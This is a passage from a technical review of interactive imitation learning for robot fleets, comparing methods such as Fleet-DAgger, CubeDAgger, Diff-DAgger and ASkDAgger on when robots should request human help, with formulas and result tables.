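| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random allocation produced a better policy than Fleet-EnsembleDAgger on two of the three tasks, and the best policy of all on the Allegro hand. But Hoque and colleagues set the random rule to use about as much human time as C.U.R., and did not do this for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, which may have learned less because it received less help. The result therefore doesn't prove that uncertainty is useless for choosing training data.

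The comparison between Random and C.U.R. is fairer. C.U.R. was clearly better on ANYmal and clearly worse on the Allegro hand, while its lead on the humanoid was smaller than the variation between runs. C.U.R. may have done worse on the hand because it spends supervisor time on resets, which leaves less time for labels. Hoque and colleagues add that on such a hard task, each reset gives the robot another chance to drop the cube.

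The researchers also trained with parts of C.U.R. removed. The full rule had more successes and a higher final ROHE than every reduced version. One reduced version left out doubt and ranked robots only by resets and violation risk. But it also lacked the special initial period, so its gap to the full rule doesn't measure the effect of doubt alone.

Early in training on the Allegro hand, using doubt alone briefly gave a much higher ROHE than the full rule because the robots requested almost no help. They also completed very few tasks during that period.

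### People as supervisors

The physical experiment used four ABB YuMi arms, each pushing a cube to a target. Two researchers on the project supervised the arms over the internet, using a keyboard to choose one of four pushes. When a cube needed a reset, someone moved it by hand. Each method had three runs of 250 steps. C.U.R. did best on successes, resets, idle time and ROHE, but only by a small margin.

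Hoque and colleagues suspect that ensemble disagreement works less well with human supervisors than with programmed ones, because a person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, which causes false alarms. In a fleet, a false alarm also delays help for another robot.

Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, try to remove these false alarms by changing what the networks output. Instead of proposing one action, each network assigns an energy to every possible action, with low energy for good ones, so it can represent several good choices at once. The system trains two such networks on different samples of the data and calculates

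divergence = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions from network 1 + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions from network 2

where E₁ and E₂ are the two networks' energies for the same action. If both networks consider left and right equally good, the divergence is close to zero, even if one happens to pick left and the other right.

They tested this on 100 simulated arms stacking cubes, supervised by 10 programs of four kinds, each kind grasping the cube by a different face. Ranking by divergence led to an average of 26.7 completed stacks, compared with none when the same kind of policy received help at random. ROHE was 7.84 with ranking and 1.66 with random help. The published rewards and ROHE values imply that all ten supervisors were busy throughout under both rules, so the difference didn't come from more supervisor time.

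This is much better evidence for ranking by uncertainty than the Fleet-DAgger results, but the robot policy was frozen, so the test measured only how well help was directed, not learning. Part of the advantage may also come from supervisors staying longer with one robot. A random rule probably moves each supervisor on after the minimum five steps, while under uncertainty ranking a supervisor can stay with an uncertain robot until the cube is in place.

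In a test with four physical arms and two people who preferred opposite routes around an obstacle, the new method completed 36.3 pushes per run, compared with 7.0 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger. Much of that gap came from the new kind of policy, which completed 20.3 pushes even without corrections.

### What a robot does while it waits

In Fleet-DAgger, a robot that needs a reset stops until a supervisor has reset it. A robot that requests help because of doubt or violation risk keeps following its own policy. It may recover, in which case the request disappears, or it may fail before a supervisor takes over. A gate that detects danger correctly can therefore fail to prevent an accident if there are too few supervisors.

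The paper counts idle time only for robots that need a reset. In the tests after training, it was almost exactly five steps per reset for every method except behaviour cloning on the humanoid, where it was 5.2. A reset takes five steps, so practically no robot had to queue. Ten supervisors could have performed 20,000 resets during the test period, and even the worst policy needed only about 12,000, so these tests provide little evidence about queues.

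Hoque and colleagues trained 100 robots with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors. With one supervisor, the walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them, and idle time became very large. Robots completed more tasks with more supervisors, but 50 supervisors were hardly better than 25, and ROHE was highest with 10. Robots also sat idle when the minimum intervention time was long, because the supervisors were busy with other robots.

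Long interventions also increase the number of supervisors a fleet needs. If a hundred robots each needed a supervisor for 42% of steps, as with ThriftyDAgger on the ring task, about 42 supervisors would be working on average, and more at busy times. Requests may cluster, because robots with the same policy have the same weaknesses.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this kind of waiting for software agents that share one person's attention. An agent can continue with other work after asking a question, or find the answer itself. If only the person can answer, the agents have no other work, and every answer takes equally long, it is best to answer the most important question first. Robot interventions vary in length, so it may be better to do a short reset before a somewhat more urgent but much longer rescue.

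### Choosing among similar requests

Ranking robots one at a time can send several supervisors to the same problem. If robots A and B are both stuck at the same kind of shelf, they will probably both have high doubt, but labels from A already teach the policy most of what B's would. Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Fleet Supervisor Allocation*, therefore score a group of robots together. Leaving out unreliable connections, the value of helping a group X is

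value(X) = Σ over all robots i of the largest M(j, i) among the robots j in X

where M(j, i) is how useful supervising robot j would be for robot i. Suppose supervising any robot is worth 1 to itself, A and B are worth 0.9 to each other, and C is worth 0.1 to either of them and they to it. Helping A and B has a value of 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, while helping A and C has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. With two supervisors, the method chooses A and C even if B has higher doubt than C.

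In simulations with 100 robots, this method increased ROHE by up to 3.37 times over existing methods. It also accounts for how likely each robot's network connection is to work, so avoiding similar requests may not explain the whole gain. In a blog post about the method, Oguzhan A. (2024) reports the largest improvements where connections were unstable. Choosing varied robots helps learning, but B is still stuck at its shelf, and a better policy will help it only after the next update.

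### Other signals for requesting help

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces ensemble disagreement with a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next. One detector checks whether the predicted future resembles the moments before earlier human takeovers, and another checks whether it is unlike anything in the training data. On five simulated kitchen tasks, with all methods set to the same target rate of interventions, this system had a higher success rate with human help and a higher return on human effort than ThriftyDAgger and PATO, which uses ensemble variance as one of its signals. The measures did not include waiting time, and people had to supervise the whole first round to provide examples of takeovers.

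Jiang and colleagues instead train a robot's alert policy on records of how much progress followed earlier interventions and how well the robot was doing by itself. This takes into account how much a person could help, which uncertainty alone doesn't measure. A robot can be very uncertain in a situation where a person couldn't help much either, and sending it the only free supervisor while others wait would waste time that another robot could use.

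## CubeDAgger: handing over control while the robot keeps moving

CubeDAgger mixes the supervisor's action with those of an ensemble at every step, so control never has to switch between them. Kobayashi designed it for robots that could fall or crash while a person was still taking over. Earlier tests mostly avoided this problem. For LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause during a handover, and ThriftyDAgger's ring simulation stops until the supervisor presses a key.

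### What a late takeover costs

If the robot can wait, a slow takeover only delays the task. Otherwise, the robot keeps moving until the person reacts. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, use a two-armed household robot on wheels that moves at up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. Suppose its policy drives it towards a table at that speed and the operator needs one second to notice and react. The robot travels 0.3 metres in that time. To avoid a jolt, it then gradually switches from the policy's command to the operator's over two seconds. If the operator commands a stop, the speed falls steadily to zero and the robot travels another 0.3 metres, or 0.6 metres in total.

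With the 2.72 seconds that drivers averaged in studies of automated cars, the total would be 1.1 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel about 38 metres in that time, before the driver started to correct it.

Late takeovers also produce worse training data, because they show the robot how to recover from errors but rarely how to avoid them. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained HG-DAgger for a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of actions from a programmed supervisor. The average reward was 4,165 with early takeovers, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

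Their remedy uses the timing of each takeover as extra information. They assume that a supervisor steps in when the errors of the last w steps add up to more than a tolerance α:

c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_w, a_w) > α

A distracted supervisor has a higher α. The supervisor grades each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash), and a network learns the cost c by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover should have a higher cost than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. The robot policy then learns to keep its cost low in every state and to copy the supervisor where labels exist.

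With human supervisors on a simulated highway, 34% of the trained policy's runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The gap was smaller at a roundabout (24% versus 36%) and at an intersection (40% versus 45%). The method makes late labels more useful, but it can't prevent the crashes that late takeovers allow during training.

### A doubt threshold that fits the ensemble

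Kobayashi's CubeDAgger makes three changes to EnsembleDAgger, in which the supervisor supplies an action at every step and nobody has to decide when to step in.

One makes the doubt threshold, σ̄, less arbitrary by training the ensemble to fit it. Let a be the supervisor's action and a₁ to a_K the K proposals. For each component of the action, training aims for

ε × σ̄ ≤ largest |a − aₖ| ≤ σ̄

where ε is a tiny constant. The upper limit keeps every proposal within σ̄ of the supervisor's action, so the standard deviation of the proposals can't exceed σ̄ either. With σ̄ = 0.1 and a supervisor's action of 0.5, for example, all the proposals should lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If training succeeds, doubt above the threshold indicates a state unlike the recorded ones. The lower limit stops all the proposals from matching the supervisor exactly, which would leave no spread to measure.

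Kobayashi builds this into the training loss:

loss = −Σₖ ln πₖ(a | s) − Σᵢ λᵢ × maxₖ ln(|aᵢ − aₖ,ᵢ| / σ̄ + ε)

The first sum rewards each output for giving the supervisor's action a high probability. In the second sum, i indexes the action's components and λ is a learned weight. A positive λ pushes the worst proposal away from the supervisor's action, and a negative λ pulls it closer.

This constraint applies only to recorded states and does not control how widely the proposals differ elsewhere. Kobayashi's ensemble is also a single network with ten separate output layers. This saves computation, but if the shared layers fail to capture something in the scene, none of the ten outputs will reflect it.

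### Combining actions instead of choosing one

EnsembleDAgger executes either the supervisor's action or the average proposal, so the robot's command can jump when control switches. CubeDAgger looks for a compromise. For each component, it finds the value c that minimises

[ Σ wₖ × |aₖ − c|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where the sum covers the K proposals and the supervisor's action. With equal weights, a p close to 1 gives the median, which ignores outliers. A p of 2 gives the mean, and a very large p gives the midpoint between the two most extreme actions.

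The system chooses p from the shape of the distribution. If ρ is the mean absolute deviation of the actions divided by their standard deviation, then

p = 1 / (1 − ρ^3.07)

with the exponent rounded. Normally distributed actions have a ρ of about 0.8, so p is 2. A few outliers lower ρ and bring p closer to 1. Kobayashi says that ρ approaches 1 for evenly spread actions, but a uniform distribution has a ρ of about 0.87, which makes p only 2.8. ρ approaches 1 when the actions form two groups of equal weight.

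Each proposal's weight is the probability density its own output assigns to it, so confident outputs count for more. For an action that is a single number, the supervisor's weight works out as

w = (3r / σ̄) × e^(d² / 2r²)

where d is the distance from the supervisor's action to the average proposal, and r is the root-mean-square distance to the individual proposals. The exponential factor is never more than 1.65, so the weight depends mainly on r. The more the robot disagrees with the supervisor, the more the supervisor counts.

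Suppose all ten outputs give a steering angle of 0.5, the supervisor steers to −0.5, and σ̄ is 0.1. Then d and r are both 1, and the supervisor's weight is about 49. If each output has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ten outputs have a combined weight of about 40. The formula then gives a very large p, and the car steers almost straight ahead. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the outputs' combined weight is only 13, and the car steers to about −0.25. EnsembleDAgger would execute either 0.5 or −0.5, depending on its threshold.

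CubeDAgger relies on the actions between the proposals being reasonable. An action halfway between two others may well be gentler for a legged robot than a sudden switch, but it could make a car crash if the two actions steer around opposite sides of an obstacle.

### Noise that changes slowly

CubeDAgger also adds random noise, for the same reason as LazyDAgger, but to the robot's proposals instead of the supervisor's actions. Independent noise at every step would make the robot shake. Kobayashi instead uses noise that drifts:

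noise now = γ × (noise before) + √(1 − γ²) × (new random number)

where γ = e^(−Δt/T), Δt is the time step and T sets how long a drift lasts. With a time step of 0.05 seconds and T = 3 seconds, γ is 0.98, so each value keeps 98% of the previous one and adds a new random number scaled by 0.18.

The system multiplies this noise by the output's standard deviation and by 2√K/3. The noise therefore shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. K independent noises tend to cancel out when the system combines the proposals, and the factor √K offsets this.

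### Simulated tests

Kobayashi tested the changes on three simulated robots: an arm that pushes an object without grasping it, a HalfCheetah that moves forward on its head, and a six-legged walker. The supervisors were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each version of the method ran with 21 random seeds.

Kobayashi used two versions of EnsembleDAgger as baselines, both with a doubt threshold of 0.1. One allowed the robot's action to differ from the supervisor's by up to 1, and the other by only 0.1. Kobayashi then added the three changes to the stricter version one at a time. The experiments measured the average score during data collection and the trained policy's score when random disturbances affected each action component 5% of the time.

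| Version | Score while collecting data | Trained policy under disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger, loose limit | Large drops | Robust |
| EnsembleDAgger, strict limit | Close to the supervisor's | Least robust |
| Strict limit + fitted threshold | About the same | Clearly more robust |
| + combined actions | Slightly lower, but better than the loose limit | About as robust as with the loose limit |
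| + drifting noise (CubeDAgger) | Slightly lower again | Most robust |

The loose limit let the robot make mistakes, which lowered its score, but it learned to recover from them. CubeDAgger learned at least as much with far smaller drops, and its scores rarely fell below the supervisor's worst score. This is good evidence that combining actions lets the robot explore with less loss of performance. However, the score measures stability only indirectly, as in EnsembleDAgger's HalfCheetah test. The programmed supervisors also react instantly, so these tests don't include the human delay that motivated the method.

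### Thirty minutes with a person

In the physical test, a four-legged robot had to scoop up three balls with a net under its body. Kobayashi mentions one human supervisor, who watched through the robot's front camera and controlled the position and tilt of its body with a six-axis mouse. Training started without demonstrations and lasted 30 one-minute episodes. At 30 actions per second, that produced 54,000 labels.

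With EnsembleDAgger under the loose limit, the robot kept control early in the episodes and made wrong movements. The supervisor gave exaggerated commands to get control back, and when control switched, the robot suddenly followed them and hit the walls. The system records the supervisor's action at every step, so the exaggerated commands presumably became training labels too.

A version of CubeDAgger with independent noise avoided the sudden switches, but the constant shaking made the robot hard to operate, and the trembling camera image made the supervisor motion sick. Kobayashi stopped testing both baselines after one trial each because they were too hard on the supervisor. Neither produced a policy that scooped all three balls.

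The full method completed three trials. The robot and supervisor together missed two balls in all the training episodes, out of 270 if every episode had three balls. The three final policies then scooped all the balls in 8 of 15 unaided attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 75%. In each of the other seven, they scooped two balls. The last ball was often hidden behind the net, and the policy acted as if it had already finished.

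These results are promising for half an hour of training from scratch. However, the real-robot baselines didn't include the strict version of EnsembleDAgger, which would have let the person take control much more easily. They also didn't include behaviour cloning, so it isn't clear that CubeDAgger does better than training on 30 minutes of ordinary demonstrations.

### The price of never letting go

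CubeDAgger removes the takeover delay because the supervisor is already acting. It also removes the main benefit of a robot gate, since the supervisor can't do other work or help a second robot. Under LazyDAgger's formula, CubeDAgger's handovers add nothing to the supervisor's burden, but every step counts as a supervisor action.

Suppose a robot gate triggered a 15-second intervention once a minute over the same half hour. The supervisor would act for 7.5 minutes instead of the full 30. CubeDAgger would take less of the person's time only if handovers added more than 45 seconds to each intervention. Handovers are unlikely to take that long for someone sitting at the controls, so the case for CubeDAgger depends on tasks where even a short delay would cause a failure.

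Kelly and colleagues would object that the person never has sole control, which they think degrades the labels. The scooping test partly supports them, because the person struggled with both sudden switching and shaking. But with drifting noise the person worked comfortably, and the executed actions were closer to the person's commands than under either baseline. Perhaps people can share control if the robot's contribution changes slowly enough for them to anticipate it. The evidence for this is weak, because the test had only one supervisor and no workload questionnaire. Kobayashi also acknowledges that people can't always choose the best action while the robot is moving, which adds errors to the labels.

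### Smoother takeovers

Other recent systems keep human takeover but make it less abrupt. In *I3L*, the operator holds motorised copies of the robot's arms, which follow the robot's movements while the policy controls it. The copies are therefore already in nearly the right position when the operator takes over, and a touch sensor in the grip detects the takeover without a button press. According to Ai and colleagues, *RoboCopilot* (2025) also synchronises its controls with the robot.

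Four rounds of HG-DAgger, with 25 attempts each, raised average autonomous success across eight tasks from 25.6% to 93.9%. Policies trained instead on 100 additional demonstrations averaged 58.3%. Operators spent 72% less time in control per attempt in the last round than in the first, but they still had to watch throughout. Ai and colleagues didn't test the same system without the moving controls, so their results don't show how much the smoother takeovers contributed.

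A person can also correct a robot without taking over. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), the policy keeps running while the person adjusts the robot's motion, and a second policy learns the adjustment. Success was 45% higher on a task with books and 30% higher on a task with a belt than when the second policy learned from takeovers.

Ai and colleagues had much less success with learned adjustments, which reached 19.6% and 46.8% in their two simulated tasks, while HG-DAgger reached 90.0% and 92.8%. However, they trained the approach on takeovers, where the correction can differ greatly from what the policy was doing, and they suspect that such large adjustments are hard to learn. The two results are compatible if learned adjustments work well only when corrections are small and smooth.

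*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* also learns an adjustment, and the robot itself requests help. The method blends the planned and corrected paths by optimisation, which avoids an abrupt switch.

The extended-reality preview in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* helps with the operator's reaction delay, whereas smooth blending only softens the change after the operator has reacted. The operator still has to inspect each preview, so the preview doesn't save attention as a robot gate would.

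### Whether an ensemble can warn in time

A warning is early enough if it leaves time for the person to react and for the correction to take effect. In the example of the household robot and the table, the reaction and correction together take three seconds, and the robot travels 0.6 metres in that time. A warning given half a metre from the table would therefore be too late, even if the prediction of a collision was reliable.

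Doubt gives poor early warning because it is measured at the robot's current state, so it may rise only after the robot has reached states unlike those in its training data. Calculating doubt for the states the robot is likely to reach in the next few seconds could help, if the system can predict those states accurately.

The experiments with ensemble gates described so far don't show that a person would have enough time to take over. ThriftyDAgger's simulation waits for the supervisor, and in SAFE-CHEM a program took over instead of a person. The MoE-DAgger comparison measures whether requests were well timed but not how long before a failure they came, and CubeDAgger sends no warnings.

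An engineer could measure the warning time by letting the robot fail in a safe setting and recording how long before each failure the ensemble's disagreement first crossed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would usually give earlier warnings but also interrupt the supervisor more often when the robot needed no help.

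## Diff-DAgger, ASkDAgger and requests for help from newer robot policies

Uncertainty is a good warning signal only where there is one right action. Many newer robot policies learn several ways of doing the same task, and some are so large that training an ensemble of five is hardly practical. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) therefore uses a single policy and requests help when the policy's plan fits its training data badly. In *ASkDAgger* (2025), an uncertain robot shows the supervisor its plan, and the supervisor approves or corrects it.

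### When several actions are right

Suppose a supervisor passed an obstacle on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. A steering angle of −0.6 takes the car to the left of the obstacle, 0.6 takes it to the right, and 0 takes it into the obstacle. Four networks output −0.6, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is 0, and doubt (their variance) is 0.36. That is 18 times the limit of 0.02 used earlier to illustrate EnsembleDAgger, so the gate requests help.

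Any of the four plans would have worked. The dangerous action is their average, which EnsembleDAgger executes whenever its tests let the robot act.

Networks trained on squared error tend to merge the two routes, but newer policies can represent both and pick one at random each time. If five such policies each choose left or right with equal probability, the possible outcomes are:

| Split between the two sides | Probability | Distance of the average from 0 | Doubt |
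|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 6% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 31% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3 and 2 | 63% | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The gate would request help on 94% of visits to this spot. More labels would not reduce the requests, because a supervisor who keeps using both sides teaches the policies both routes.

Such forks can also keep a robot from requesting help in unfamiliar states. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of doubt over 1,000 training states. If 20 of these are forks with a doubt of at least 0.23 and the rest have a doubt below 0.02, the threshold is at least 0.23. An unfamiliar state with a doubt of 0.1 then triggers no request, although its doubt is more than five times that of any training state that isn't a fork.

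ConformalDAgger, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a single interval, which has a similar problem. If the robot proposes −0.6 and the supervisor steers to 0.6, the interval must extend 1.2 on either side of the robot's action to include the supervisor's, so it also includes the steering that causes the collision.

### How Diff-DAgger uses a training loss

A diffusion policy makes a plan by starting with random numbers and gradually removing the noise. In Diff-DAgger's simulated stacking task, a plan is a sequence of 32 actions. At each denoising step, the network takes the robot's observation and the noisy plan and makes the plan slightly less noisy. After 16 steps, the robot executes the first eight actions, then plans again. Different random numbers can lead to different plans, so a single policy can pass an obstacle on either side.

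To train the network, a computer mixes a demonstrated plan a with random noise ε:

noisy plan = √α × a + √(1 − α) × ε

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the plan remains. For a single action of 0.6, noise of −1 and an α of 0.64, the result is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.12. The network must separate the action from the noise using this value, the noise level and the observation. The training loss is the squared error of its prediction.

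Diff-DAgger calculates the same loss while the robot works:

1. The policy generates a plan for the current observation.
2. The system makes 512 copies of the plan and adds different noise to each.
3. The network tries to separate the plan from the noise in every copy, and the system averages the errors.
4. If the average is above a high percentile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th, for a set number of steps in a row, usually two, the system requests help.
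5. The supervisor finishes the task from there, and these actions join the training data.

At a fork, the network has been trained to remove noise from both kinds of plan, so the loss should be low whichever side the policy chooses. It has had no such training in an unfamiliar state, so the loss there tends to be high. Lee and colleagues checked this with a point that could move around a circle in either direction. The ensemble's proposals varied widely both where the two paths split and far from the data, but the diffusion loss distinguished the two cases.

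Diff-DAgger solves the problem of several right actions, but its test still compares the policy's plan with what the same policy has learned. If the policy has learned a wrong action for a familiar situation, it may reproduce that action with a low loss. Diff-DAgger can then miss the mistake, just as an ensemble can when all its members agree on the same wrong action.

### Diff-DAgger compared with ensembles

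Lee and colleagues compared Diff-DAgger with an ensemble of five diffusion policies and with ThriftyDAgger. The simulated tasks were stacking one cube on another, pushing a T-shaped block to a target and plugging in a charger. They ran the pushing task once with a single programmed supervisor and once with two, one trained to turn the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

To test failure prediction, they trained policies that succeeded about half the time and let each attempt the task 100 times without help. In the table, the first number is the share of failed attempts in which the gate would have requested help. The second is the share of successful attempts it would have needlessly interrupted.

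| Task, from camera images | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
| Pushing, one supervisor | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
| Pushing, two supervisors | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |
| Plugging | 68% / 18% | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% |

With one supervisor on the pushing task, the ensemble requested help in nearly every attempt, but with two it missed 71% of the failures. Lee and colleagues think the two supervisors' different routes raised the variance in the training data, which made the gate insensitive to unfamiliar states. Forks have this effect on a percentile threshold. The explanation is plausible, particularly because they had lowered the threshold from the 99th percentile to the 90th for this task, which should have produced more requests. However, they had also begun requiring two high readings in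 a row instead of one, which should have produced fewer.

Some of the published figures for the plugging task must be wrong. Accuracy, the share of all attempts that a gate judges correctly, must lie between the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it leaves alone. For the ensemble, those shares are 22% and 27%, but the published accuracy is 37%. ThriftyDAgger's published accuracy is also outside its possible range.

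On each task, all methods also used the same percentile and number of consecutive readings. A different setting might have suited the ensemble better, particularly on tasks where it requested help in almost every attempt.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies with each method, starting from 20 demonstrations. Every method ended with the same number of demonstrations, counting each intervention as one. The table gives the success rate over 100 unaided attempts.

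| Task, from camera images | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Ensemble | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 60 | 85% | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Pushing, one supervisor | 100 | 72% | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Pushing, two supervisors | 100 | 71% | 59% | 68% | 79% |
| Plugging | 100 | 49% | 37% | 47% | 84% |

When the policies received images, the ensemble did better than behaviour cloning with one supervisor on the pushing task and worse with two. When they received the block's exact position instead, the ensemble did slightly worse in both cases. So the evidence that a second supervisor specifically harms an ensemble is weaker than the evidence that Diff-DAgger is the better method for these policies. Diff-DAgger had the highest success rate on every task with either kind of input.

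Lee and colleagues also tested Diff-DAgger on a real robot arm with a person as supervisor, but they compared it only with behaviour cloning, not with an ensemble. Diff-DAgger's policy succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at stacking and 19 of 20 at loading bread into a toaster, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 12 and 16. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### The cost of five large policies

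Training five networks is practical when they are small, like those in EnsembleDAgger's HalfCheetah tests, but not when they are large. If a policy has four billion weights and each takes two bytes, the weights alone occupy 8 gigabytes of memory. Five copies occupy 40 gigabytes, all the memory of the graphics processor that Lee and colleagues used. Training each network requires several times as much memory as storing its weights.

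Lee and colleagues found that one round of training and recalibration for the pushing task with images took 0.54 hours of computing time with Diff-DAgger and about 4.2 hours, 7.8 times as long, with the ensemble. The difference matters if a supervisor is waiting to continue.

| Part of the work | How much longer the ensemble took |
|---|---|
| Training | 5.1 times |
| Setting the threshold | 48 times |
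| Generating an action | 3.8 times |

Setting the ensemble's threshold takes a long time because all five policies must generate a plan for every training example, and each plan requires 16 steps of noise removal. Diff-DAgger already has a demonstrated plan for every example, so it only has to add noise to copies of that plan and run the network once on the batch.

Large policies also tend to start from weights already trained on other robots or tasks. If all members of an ensemble start from the same weights, they lack the random differences that make ordinary ensembles disagree in unfamiliar states. In Young's linear example, the weight that training never changes would be identical in every member, so the members would agree perfectly however unfamiliar the input. Training each member on a different sample of the data could restore some disagreement, but probably less than among five networks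 trained from scratch.

### ASkDAgger: approving or correcting a plan

ASkDAgger is for robots that already have skills such as grasping and placing and only need to learn where to apply them. Its main tests use a policy called CLIPort, which takes a written command and an overhead image of a table. CLIPort scores every point in the image as a place to pick something up or put it down.

The uncertainty signal is the entropy of the probabilities p that the policy assigns to these points:

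entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one point, about 0.69 if two points are equally likely and about 2.3 if ten are. Two equally good objects therefore raise ASkDAgger's uncertainty, just as two good routes raise disagreement within an ensemble. ASkDAgger's false alarms are less work for the supervisor, however, because the supervisor sees the planned points on a screen and can approve them without taking control.

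The supervisor has three possible responses:

- **Approve the plan.** The robot carries it out, and the plan becomes a demonstration.
- **Mark the correct points.** The robot carries out the corrected plan, which becomes the demonstration.
- **Relabel the plan as well.** If the command was to insert the red bolt and the robot planned to pick up the green one, the plan is wrong for that command but right for another. The supervisor can save it under the command "insert the green bolt" and then mark the correct points for the red bolt. One request thus produces two demonstrations.

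The approvals and rejections also influence how often each demonstration appears in training. Its priority is

1 − r × (10^(1 − c) − 1) / 9

where r is 1 for an approved plan, −1 for a rejected one and 0 if there was no verdict. The value c is the average of the policy's uncertainty and the age of the demonstration, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A new mistake made with no uncertainty has a priority of 2, and a new success with no uncertainty has a priority of 0. If the uncertainty was 0.6 in both cases, c is 0.3 and the priorities are about 1.45 and 0.55. Training therefore concentrates on confident mistakes and spends little time on what the robot already does well. As demonstrations age, the verdict matters less, because it concerns an earlier version of the policy.

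### A threshold based on the robot's mistakes

ASkDAgger's gate adjusts its threshold to meet a target the engineer chooses. The target can be the share of wrong plans that lead to a request (the sensitivity), the share of correct plans that go ahead without one (the specificity), or a minimum success rate for the robot and supervisor together. ThriftyDAgger instead sets its thresholds at quantiles, so that a fixed share of past states exceeds them, whether or not the robot made mistakes in those states.

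1. The system collects recent plans with their uncertainty and the supervisor's verdicts.
2. It corrects older uncertainty values for the overall trend, since a policy usually becomes more certain as it trains.
3. It fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of a mistake at each level of uncertainty.
4. For plans that nobody checked, it draws a verdict at random from this curve.
5. It finds the threshold that would have met the target, repeats step 4 several times and takes the median threshold.

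The system also requests a verdict at random on a fixed share of plans. Otherwise it would have verdicts only for uncertain plans and could not learn how often confident ones fail. These random checks count towards the target. If σ is the share of mistakes that the threshold itself catches and one plan in five gets a random check, a target of 90% requires

σ + 0.2 × (1 − σ) = 0.9

which gives σ = 0.875. Out of 40 wrong plans, the threshold has to catch 35, and the random checks should catch one of the remaining five.

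The researchers first tested the gate on recognising handwritten digits, where they could repeat each training run ten times. With a target of catching 90% of mistakes and random checks on one image in ten, the gate caught 89.9%. Without the estimated verdicts in step 4, it caught only 62.8%. With random checks on one image in five, the gate still caught 90%, but the published figures imply that it also requested labels for about half of the images the network had classified correctly. A well-calibrated threshold meets the target for missed mistakes, but it still triggers many unnecessary requests when the uncertainty signal is weak.

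### ASkDAgger's demonstrations and supervisor time

The researchers trained ten CLIPort policies with each method on four simulated tasks, such as packing objects into a box and putting blocks into bowls. Each policy trained on 300 demonstrations supplied by a program. An ASkDAgger request yields one or two demonstrations, so ASkDAgger must have needed 150 to 300 requests per policy. The supervisor marked the correct points for only some of these requests, whereas SafeDAgger, the altered version of ThriftyDAgger and a plain active method required marked points for all 300 demonstrations.

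ASkDAgger matched or outperformed the other methods when tested on the kinds of objects named in the training commands, and it clearly outperformed them on new ones. On the packing tasks, however, the "new" objects had sometimes been on the table during training, although no command had mentioned them. When the robot planned to pick one up by mistake, relabelling turned the mistake into a demonstration with that object. The packing results therefore aren't evidence that the policy can handle objects it has never seen.

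Whether the method saves work depends on how long each response takes. The researchers tested it on a real arm that inserted bolts into a model engine. They collected 150 demonstrations and timed the supervisor in a 45-minute recording.

| Response | Supervisor's time | Total time, including the robot's work |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 3.7 seconds | About 37 seconds |
| Mark the correct points | 7.0 seconds | About 40 seconds |
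| Relabel | 7.5 seconds | About 8 seconds |

Approving a plan takes about half as long as marking the correct points, but this saves only three seconds in a cycle where the robot needs about 25 seconds to move. Relabelling is the fastest way to get an extra demonstration because the robot doesn't have to carry it out.

The researchers also compared the simulated results under different assumptions about how much effort each response takes. If only marking points counts as effort, ASkDAgger is clearly better. If all three responses take equal effort, it requires more effort than the other methods during training and is better only with the new objects. The measured times fall between these two extremes. The supervisor in this test was already looking at the screen, and the times don't include stopping other work to respond.

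High-level plans also make requests for help easier to handle. A robot about to grasp a bolt can wait for approval, but a car or a walking robot can't show a person every steering or joint command before executing it. The ASkDAgger paper therefore recommends the method for decisions that come at a moderate rate.

### Unfamiliar states and predicted takeovers

Other recent gates still have a human take over but replace ensemble disagreement with a different signal. RND-DAgger, from *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, measures only whether the state is unfamiliar. It doesn't compare actions, so two good routes don't cause a false alarm as long as both are in the data. An intervention ends after the state has looked familiar for a minimum number of steps.

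The researchers compared it with EnsembleDAgger in a racing game, on HalfCheetah and in a three-dimensional maze. They did eight training runs for each method and used programs as supervisors. They added the minimum time to EnsembleDAgger too.

| | RND-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | EnsembleDAgger with minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: success | 94.4% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| Racing: supervisor time | 27.8 minutes | 52.3 minutes | 30.4 minutes |
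| HalfCheetah: score | 2,490 | 2,489 | 2,502 |
| HalfCheetah: supervisor time | 6.6 minutes | 11.8 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Maze: success | 71.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
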